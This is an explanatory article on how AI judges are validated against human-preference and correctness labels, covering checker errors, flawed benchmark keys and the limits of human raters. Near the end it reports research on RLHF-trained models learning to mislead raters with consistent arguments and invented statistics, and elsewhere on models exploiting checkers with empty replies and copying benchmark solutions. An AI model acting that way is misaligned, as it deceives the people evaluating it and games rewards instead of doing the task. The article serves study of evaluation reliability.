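# Correctness and human preference as ground truth for AI judges

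## What does it mean to check an AI judge against a ground truth?

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores other models' answers or picks the better of two. Developers use judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and because much of what people ask for, such as a travel post about Hawaii or an explanation of fiscal policy for a five-year-old, has no single right answer that a simple program could look for. Judges make mistakes, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how often. The usual method is to compare the judge's verdicts with labels from a source that people already trust. In this field, those labels are called "ground truth". Most of them come either from checking whether an answer is correct or from recording which answer a person chose.

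### Judges, reward models and their uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, from 1 to 10 in this paper. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a worked solution to compare against, which is useful for mathematics. The judge's instructions are written in ordinary prose, and in this paper they told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let an answer's length influence it.

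A reward model, like an AI judge, evaluates answers, but it outputs only a number for each one, without giving reasons. The answer with the higher number counts as the better one. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers that people have compared. The distinction between reward models and judges is not sharp, since a judge's choices can replace a reward model's numbers in training, and researchers test both on the same data.

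*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for an AI judge. A judge can rank models, as when a laboratory collects answers from two versions of a chatbot and counts how often the judge prefers each. It can supply the training signal, so that a model becomes more likely to produce whatever the judge scores highly. It can also select which of a model's many answers to a question to show the user. The same error rate does different damage in each case. Random mistakes largely cancel out in a ranking over hundreds of questions, but a model trained on a judge can learn the judge's mistakes, and when a judge selects an answer, a single mistake may mean that the user reads a worse one.

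### Pairwise accuracy

To test a judge, researchers assemble a validation set of questions, answers and labels. The most common item in the set is a response pair, which has two answers to the same question and a label that marks one as better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the marked answer. A judge that picks the marked answer in 150 of 200 pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 75%, while guessing gives about 50%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the same calculation for a reward model, which scores both answers and is correct on a pair if the marked answer gets the higher score.

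Judges react to the order of the answers, which complicates the check. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of deliberately similar answers and then swapped the order, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, gave the same verdict in both orders in only 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Researchers therefore often run each pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts contradict each other, Zheng and colleagues counted the result as a tie, whereas Tan and colleagues count it as an error. Under the second rule, a judge that always prefers the first answer scores zero, although it would have scored about 50% on a single run in random order. Readers therefore need to know which rule each validation set uses before comparing accuracies from two of them.

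### How human agreement became the standard

In 2023, existing tests did not measure what users liked about chatbots. Multiple-choice exams barely distinguished a model trained for conversation from the raw model underneath it, though users strongly preferred the conversational one. Zheng and colleagues therefore collected human votes from two sources. MT-bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics; 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month, and the study used a random sample of 3,000.

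GPT-4 agreed with the MT-bench experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%, and this result made the method respectable. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched the visitors' votes 87% of the time. Later work often repeats the claim, based on these figures, that AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time.

All three agreement figures leave out ties and self-contradictory verdicts, which removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the experts on the first-turn MT-bench questions. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with experts on 66% of votes, experts agreed with each other on 63%, and the Arena figure drops to 64%. Chance is 33% here because there are three possible verdicts. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, so a validation set full of lopsided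 pairs makes a judge look better than it would on closely matched ones.

A judge can agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other without being better than they are. Suppose three experts vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, so human-to-human agreement is 33%, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three experts, or 67%. The judge can therefore beat the human-to-human figure just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues explain this in an appendix, but people who quote their 85% figure rarely mention it.

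The same study also tested whether GPT-4 could judge correctness, using ten mathematics questions with the answers shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials, including on some questions that it could solve when asked directly. Showing the judge its own independent solution first cut the failures to 3 of 20. The test is tiny and the model is long out of date, but the result shows that a judge can match human votes on general chat and still accept wrong answers in mathematics.

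In 2023, Zheng and colleagues wanted an inexpensive substitute for human preference, and for that purpose the human vote is correct by definition. This became a problem when the vote became the standard for judges in general. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) treats Arena votes as ground truth for chat, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) still describes alignment with human judgments as the central criterion for judges. Tan and colleagues objected that crowd workers cannot reliably tell which answer to a hard question is correct, so a judge could get a perfect score by repeating their errors.

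### Who supplies the label, and what the question was

Ground-truth labels differ in who supplies them (a person or a program) and in what the labeler had to decide (which answer is preferable, or whether an answer is correct). These vary independently, so there are four combinations. People often describe the dispute as one between "human" and "objective" labels, which conflates the two differences.

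| | Which answer is preferable? | Is this answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| **A person supplies the label** | Visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena | Experts who mark answers against a reference |
| **A program supplies the label** | GPT-4's verdicts, used as labels for training other judges | Answer keys and program tests |

Most of the argument has been about the top left and the bottom right. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes both kinds of ground truth in a single benchmark, PPE. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which uses PPE, the preference half has 16,038 pairs and the correctness half has 2,555 questions with 32 answers each. The correctness questions come from tasks whose answers software can check, such as competition mathematics and short programming problems.

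Human labels can record correctness rather than taste, as in the top right. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three experts marked each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 for partial coverage, and 0 for a failure or a factual conflict. The questions came from six collections, including technical support and corporate filings. Then 54 AI judges marked the same answers in the same way.

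Han and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters match on 90% of answers and chance alone would produce 50%, κ is 0.8. The average κ between experts was 0.801. Many earlier studies had reported correlation instead. Han and colleagues show why this is too lenient with the example of a judge that always marks 0.3 points too low. Such a judge can have a correlation of 0.95 with the experts but a κ of only 0.45. Of the 54 judges, 36 reached their threshold for correlation (0.80), and 27 of those also passed the κ test, which required a judge to agree with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better.

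Four of the 27 judges agreed with the experts more than the experts' own variation would predict. They may be more reliable than a single expert, or they may be overlooking real differences of interpretation. Han and colleagues say their data cannot settle which, and I don't see how it could, since the experts' marks are its only standard. I would not put much weight on the category anyway, because the estimate of normal human variation comes from just three pairs of experts, and a judge with a κ of 0.804 was among the four while GPT-4.5, at 0.806, was not.

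*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the same style of argument. It accepts its judges because their κ with the consensus of five experts (0.77 to 0.84 on three kinds of mark) falls within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. That is a sound reason to let a judge replace the experts, but it doesn't show whether the experts were right.

In the bottom left, no person is involved. Some of the judges that Tan and colleagues tested had learned from GPT-4's verdicts instead of human ones. Comparing a judge with such labels measures how closely it resembles GPT-4, and agreement among judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges scoring on subjective criteria agreed with one another about as much as a human panel did, but their agreement with the panel was only 58–66% as high as the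 panel members' agreement with one another. This gap nearly disappeared on the one set of criteria that could be verified. A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that it agrees with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) ran a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, three times on each of 300 answers. The model repeated its exact score 97% of the time, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters.

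Real labels do not always fit a single category. The MT-bench raters worked from nearly the same instructions as the judge, which listed accuracy alongside creativity and depth, and they could look at a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. Arena visitors had no such help and voted as they liked. Both sets of votes are called human preference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study combines several qualities into a single measure.

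### One question, two answers

In an invented example, a student asks, "I cycle 60 km at 30 km/h and come back the same way at 20 km/h. What is my average speed?" Answer A opens with a friendly sentence, lists the two speeds under a heading, gives the formula (30 + 20) / 2, and concludes in bold type that the average is 25 km/h. Answer B is only "24 km/h. 120 km in 5 hours." B is right because the ride out takes two hours and the ride back takes three, so the slower speed counts for more.

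A program with the answer key compares each final number with 24 and marks B as better. An expert with a reference answer does the same, giving A a 0 and B a 1. A visitor to a voting site has no key. If she works through the problem, she will probably choose B, but if she skims, A looks careful, and she may well make the same mistake herself. Suppose she votes for A. A language model that supplies the label under instructions like those used in 2023 could choose either answer, because it is told to give credit for depth and detail as well as accuracy.

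A judge that picks B on this pair is right according to the answer key but wrong according to the vote.

Neither the key's label nor the vote is what people wanted to measure, which social scientists call the construct. If the construct is sound reasoning, the key doesn't measure it, because a lucky guess of 24 gets the same label as a derivation. If the construct is usefulness to the student, the key leaves out most of it. Suppose an answer C reaches 24 and explains why the slower leg weighs more. B and C would get the same label from the key, although C is plainly the better reply for someone who is learning. The vote could reflect that difference, but the student votes before she has used the answer, and she might have voted differently after handing in 25 and losing the marks.

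A better judge does not fix a label that measures something other than what a study is designed to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study designed to count false assertions by cooperating AI agents. Its judge instead looked for any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's error was counted as hallucinating. Labels from three capable judges had the same fault under the same scoring. The errors also did not average out, because such reports were more common under one of the conditions being compared.

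High agreement can hide this kind of failure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with two sorts of edit. When an edit left the construct alone, the verdicts mostly stayed the same, as they should (a score of 0.945). When a minimal edit changed the construct, the verdicts should have changed too, but mostly did not (0.319). A judge that always returned the same verdict would get a perfect score on the first measure. The test covers only one construct, and the paper leaves open whether others would give the same result. It recommends that researchers state how they obtained each label in a validation set. This takes one sentence, and nobody can reconstruct the information later from a file that records only "A is better" for the cycling question.

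## What does a correctness label measure, and when is it wrong?

A program assigns the correctness label for the cycling question by comparing part of the answer with something a person prepared earlier, such as a key, a set of tests or a formal statement. It does not work out the average speed itself. The label can therefore be wrong, even though an answer either gives 24 km/h or doesn't. The comparison can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and which error is more common depends on the type of check.

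### Matching against an answer key

A matching program extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. A match means that the program found the two expressions equal. A program that compares characters will reject "0.5" if the key is "1/2", even though the two are equal. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of checker errors and conclude that matching programs mostly err by rejecting right answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are right, but on average they recognise only 86–93% of the right answers, and only 35–58% in general science. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of mathematically identical rewrites.

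These errors matter when a researcher pairs one accepted and one rejected answer to each question. If the rejected answer was right but oddly formatted, both answers are right, and the judge can choose either without making a mistake. Tan and colleagues added a filter to JudgeBench for such format errors.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, largely avoids the formatting trouble. A model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, so a program can compare values instead of text. The answer key can still be wrong. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, from Epoch AI, which maintains the set, describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the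 problems, though people had not yet checked the flags.

Physics keys have similar faults. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limit of what models can do, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, requires an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is just as standard, and a model that uses it is labeled incorrect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked six physics benchmarks. All six had flaws, which on balance understated what the models could do.

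### Letting a model do the comparison

A language model given the reference answer can replace the matching program. It can handle unusual notation and answers in full sentences, but the label is then only another model's opinion.

A language model used as a checker is often too lenient. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, on 500 competition mathematics problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But one reward model that researchers used as a checker was too strict, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39% of right ones.

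In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave checkers the correct reference alongside replies that contained no answer, only punctuation or a stock opening phrase. They had noticed the problem when a model in training began producing such openings and was still rewarded. On one set of general questions, Llama-3-70B accepted 66% of the empty replies on average and GPT-4o accepted 10%, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted under 1%. Zhao and colleagues then trained new checkers with 20,000 extra examples of empty openings labelled as wrong, which brought the rate close to zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study in which judges given similar training still accepted 9–31% of empty replies found by a new search. This weakness matters most when a checker supplies rewards, because a model in training can learn to exploit it. An ordinary validation set contains few empty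 replies, so general leniency is a bigger problem there.

### Running the code

Unit tests are the usual check for programming tasks. They run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing means the code gave the expected results on those inputs, but it may still fail on others. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, an early set of programming problems, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

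Tests also reject good code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems drawn from real repairs to open-source software, and three engineers vetted each one before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the description left open. For example, one problem from the pylint project has many valid solutions, but its tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description does not mention, so any solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that was not in the description. One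 problem from the sympy project describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are more common among such problems. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. They are unlikely to be all sound, because auditing failures reveals little about tests that let bad code through. In a separate study that Gupta and Joshi cite, for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems sampled, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

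OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither figure includes faults that the filter missed. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

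A model can also pass from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Such a pass is poor evidence of what the model can do, but it may be harmless for testing a judge, since the judge has to decide whether the code works and copied code usually does.

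### Formal proof

A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics, comes closest to a label that cannot be wrong. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows and that the proof establishes the formal statement. But somebody had to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel does not check the translation. If the translator writes contradictory conditions, such as that a number is greater than 5 and less than 3, every conclusion follows from them and the proof is trivial.

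Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 findings. They could certify 398 mechanically, including statements with counterexamples and vacuously true theorems. The other findings are uncertified, so 4,833 is not a count of broken problems. The defects lower scores when a statement is false and therefore unprovable, but raise them when a theorem is vacuous and therefore trivial to prove.

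### Right answers for wrong reasons

Apart from formal proof, these checks test only the result. Suppose the cycling question is multiple choice, with options of 20, 24, 25 and 30 km/h. A model writes that the average of 30 and 20 is 25, but that the cyclist will be tired on the way home, so the answer must be a little lower, at 24. This matches the key, so the answer is labeled correct. A model that can solve 60% of such questions and guesses blindly on the rest will score 70% on average, so one in seven of its "correct" labels comes from luck.

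Lucky guesses are rarer when a question has no answer options, but flawed reasoning is no rarer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics read solutions whose final answers were right. The share with a wrong step was 3.5% for primary-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% for two harder sets, and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad set. The solutions came from 2024 models, so these rates are out of date.

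Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 of 154 right answers that three 2026 models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave to their physics questions. Most of these steps did no harm, because the model corrected the error later, made it in a side remark, or made a slip that the answer did not depend on. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two cases. In one, the question asked whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about the amplitude rather than the frequency.

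Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct came from guessing, searching or some other shortcut. The highest figure is for GPT-4.1, an old model. For the three models that Yeadon and colleagues also tested, the range is 8% to 21%. Shortcuts are more common on harder problems, rising from 2.2% of all solutions on textbook problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

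Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from their definitions. Ren and colleagues' count includes solutions that contain no false statement but avoid the method the problem was meant to test. In their main example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut, but the argument is sound, because a number has only one prime factorisation and the matching product therefore proves the answer is right.

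Ren and colleagues' detector, a panel of language models, missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. They call their figures lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in the expert-labelled sample. But at these error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions used a shortcut. The error rates evidently vary, since the detector flagged almost nothing on easy problems, so the true figures for strong models could be higher or lower than reported.

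### Marking every step

Labelling each step deals directly with the tired-cyclist answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes PRM800K, a data set in which people marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The labellers could see the right final answer but no worked solution, and in the second phase they stopped at the first negative step. ProcessBench records only the earliest wrong step, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a later step that builds on an error.

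Step labels are harder to get right than final-answer labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first wrong one. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five experts gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% of solutions. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the solutions that experts found hardest to mark, which a judge may well find hard too.

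Some disagreements are about convention. *LeanPRM* (2026), which labels steps by translating them into Lean, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. So *LeanPRM* can mark a true but unexplained step as an error when ProcessBench would accept it. Translation also causes errors. In one class of rejected steps, an audit found the mathematics sound in 26 of 30 cases, so the researchers left such classes out of their data. Neither convention measures how well a solution is explained, which would take a rubric.

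### What label errors do to a judge's score

Suppose a judge picks the truly better answer in a pair with probability a, and the label is wrong with probability e, independently of what the judge does. The judge agrees with the label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e). It also agrees if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e, because with only two answers there is only one wrong choice. The measured accuracy m is the sum:

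m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For a = 0.9 and e = 0.1, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Label errors lower the judge's measured accuracy by eight points, and they account for half of its apparent mistakes.

The formula is equivalent to m = e + (1 − 2e)a. With 10% label errors, a perfect judge scores 90% and a coin flip still scores 50%. A ten-point gap between two judges shrinks to eight points, but their order stays the same. Anyone who knows e can recover the true accuracy as a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e). But the correction needs a good estimate of e. A measured accuracy of 82% corresponds to a true accuracy of 90% if e is 10%, but only 86% if e is 5%.

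As a judge improves, label errors account for a larger share of its disagreements with the labels. If a judge is right 98% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong, 72% of its apparent mistakes are label errors. A benchmark in which a few percent of the labels are wrong may therefore be nearly useless for comparing strong judges, even if it is adequate for comparing weak ones.

Real checks rarely make both kinds of error equally often. Gupta and Joshi give a general version in which the rate of accepting wrong answers can differ from the rate of rejecting right ones. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives the difference between a right answer's chance of being labeled "correct" and a wrong answer's. In the competition mathematics comparison above, this difference is 90 percentage points for the rule-based program and 50 for the language model.

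### When the judge and the label share mistakes

The derivation assumes that the judge is no more likely to err on pairs with a wrong label. Without that assumption, let w be the share of pairs on which the judge and the label are both wrong. Then:

m = a − e + 2w

When the judge's true accuracy a is 0.9 and the label error rate e is 0.1, independent errors make both wrong on a share w = 0.01 of items, and the judge's measured accuracy is 0.82, as before. If the judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the labels, w is 0.1 and its measured accuracy is 1. A perfect judge would score 0.9 on the same labels and rank below the flawed one. Shared errors can therefore reverse the ranking of judges, while independent errors only narrow the gaps between them.

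Language models share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. So when one language model supplies the label and another is the judge being tested, it is a poor assumption that their errors are independent.

Showing the judge a wrong key has the same effect. Yeadon and colleagues asked seven models to look for reasoning errors in 82 solutions with wrong final answers, but told them that those answers were known to be correct. The models flagged an error 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer at all. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had located the exact error without a key, it passed the solution when given the false one. Strong models were also affected; Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, flagged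 83% of the solutions without a key and 19% with the false one. Since about one in six of the physics keys was defective, a judge can easily be shown a wrong key by accident. The judge then agrees with a label that came from the same bad key, and its measured accuracy goes up.

A judge that isn't given the answer key might still have learned it in training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some SWE-bench Verified problems.

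The easiest way to look for label errors is to inspect the cases where a good model disagrees with the label, much as OpenAI did with the problems that o3 kept failing. This misses any errors that the model and the label share. To find those, someone has to check a random sample that includes pairs on which the two agree, without first seeing the label or the model's verdict.

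## Can human raters tell which answer is correct?

A rater who votes for the wrong answer to the cycling question may have missed the mistake, or may have noticed it and still preferred that answer's layout and tone. The label is the same in both cases. A rater who missed the mistake might choose differently with more time, a search engine or clearer instructions, whereas the vote of one who noticed it already reflects her preference. How often raters miss errors depends a great deal on what they can check and how long they have.

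### How people supply preference labels

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor can keep chatting with two anonymous models until one seems better, and then votes that the first answer is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they ask for comparisons instead of scores because so many different people would struggle to apply one scoring standard. Visitors don't have to check facts or give reasons, but they choose the question, so some of them know the subject well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert on Italian comics who kept challenging a model and eventually caught it inventing things.

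More than a third of Arena votes have no winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" among 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Researchers drop these votes when they turn Arena data into preference pairs, because each pair needs a winner. This loses some information about correctness, since visitors can reject two wrong answers only by choosing "both are bad".

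The meaning of "both are bad" votes also drifts over time. Chen and colleagues found that the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models. It rose even among votes from the same network address. Visitors may have raised their standards or begun to notice more flaws, but the data don't show which. Votes that named a winner were steadier. The stronger model won about 66.5% of them during 2024, with no trend.

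Researchers have more control over paid annotators. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a recruitment website for studies, and accepted only people with perfect approval records. Each annotator saw two answers at a time and rated both from 1 to 5, so two equal scores made a tie. OpenAI's contractors have far more resources. Those in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) came from the pool that supplies ChatGPT's training labels and had a median of five years' Python programming experience. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, and they typically spent about 50 minutes writing a review of one answer. When contractors compared reviews, the researchers counted a tie as half a win for each side.

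"Human preference" can therefore mean an anonymous click or most of an hour's work by a programmer.

### When experts repeat the vote

Chiang and colleagues checked Arena votes by having graduate students relabel 160 comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, and 160 of GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They were instructed to check facts with a search engine, and took three to five minutes per comparison.

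| GPT-4-Turbo compared with | Visitors and expert 1 agree | Visitors and expert 2 agree | The two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues estimate that the experts agreed with each other 5–10 points more often than with visitors, and attribute most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This explanation fits the Llama comparisons, where the gap is about 14 points. But in the GPT-3.5 comparisons there is hardly any gap, and the second expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the first expert. The experts disagreed with each other mostly on questions without a single right answer.

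Both experts chose GPT-4-Turbo more often than the visitors did, against both opponents. Against Llama-2-13B, for example, visitors chose it 81.2% of the time and the experts 89.4% and 86.9%. Visitors may overlook errors that a search would reveal, which would explain the gap, since the weaker model presumably makes more of them. Careless voting could also explain it, because random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that random votes making up 10% of a set of Arena data could move two of three models by five places in the ranking. It also notes that such votes are hard to detect because they resemble honest choices between two nearly equal answers.

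Many conversations contain little that can be fact-checked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* fact-checked 50 conversations and found that most concerned recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses made factual claims, but 9 of those contained at least one error. The errors were usually plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user chose the response with the most errors. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a quick reader could easily miss errors like these.

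### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments on what raters overlook. The first used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by models. One group of crowdworkers marked the texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts by whatever criteria they liked. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, much more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented the material in the request.

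Inattention doesn't explain this, because when the researchers slipped in answers to a different question, raters scored them below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. But the crowdworkers who marked errors reported more factual errors and more self-contradiction in the misplaced answers, although neither depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge the details. If so, even a separate rating for accuracy will partly reflect how much the rater likes the answer.

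The second experiment varied the tone. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly, and either in technical language or as if to a child. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and scored how assertive and complex each of the 1,500 answers was. Because the instructions might also have changed the true number of errors, the researchers marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and treated those marks as expert labels.

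Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones, so a confident tone hid errors from them. Crowdworkers saw more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers saw fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to claim less, so there was less to get wrong. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors. Telling models to be cautious also made them refuse more often (24% of the time, up from 3.5%), but the results hold with or without the refusals.

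The expert labels are the weak point because they come from the people who proposed the hypothesis, and Hosking and colleagues concede that the labels are not strictly unbiased. The experiment compares error rates across groups of answers, so it does not measure how often a rater who sees one correct and one incorrect answer picks the incorrect one.

Hosking and colleagues also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, and 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These figures don't prove that people preferred answers with errors, because every answer they preferred could in principle have come from the 48% without errors.

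### Answers trained to win approval

Measuring raters' accuracy directly requires questions with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two sets of such questions to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common practice of training a language model with a reward model that has learned from human judgments.

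The reading task used questions about long passages, each question with one right and one wrong option. The model chose an option and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them the question, the passage and the model's argument. Each person had three minutes to decide which option was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

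To train the model on the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. They then compared how well raters judged answers from before and after RLHF, using 250 questions per task.

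| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the models had barely become more accurate. On the reading task, raters did only slightly better than guessing (which is wrong half the time) even before RLHF, and with one of the two reward models they did worse than guessing afterward. Raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes both times on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

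The wrong answers had changed in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Before training, the model's arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and their invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied on tests. Wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote.

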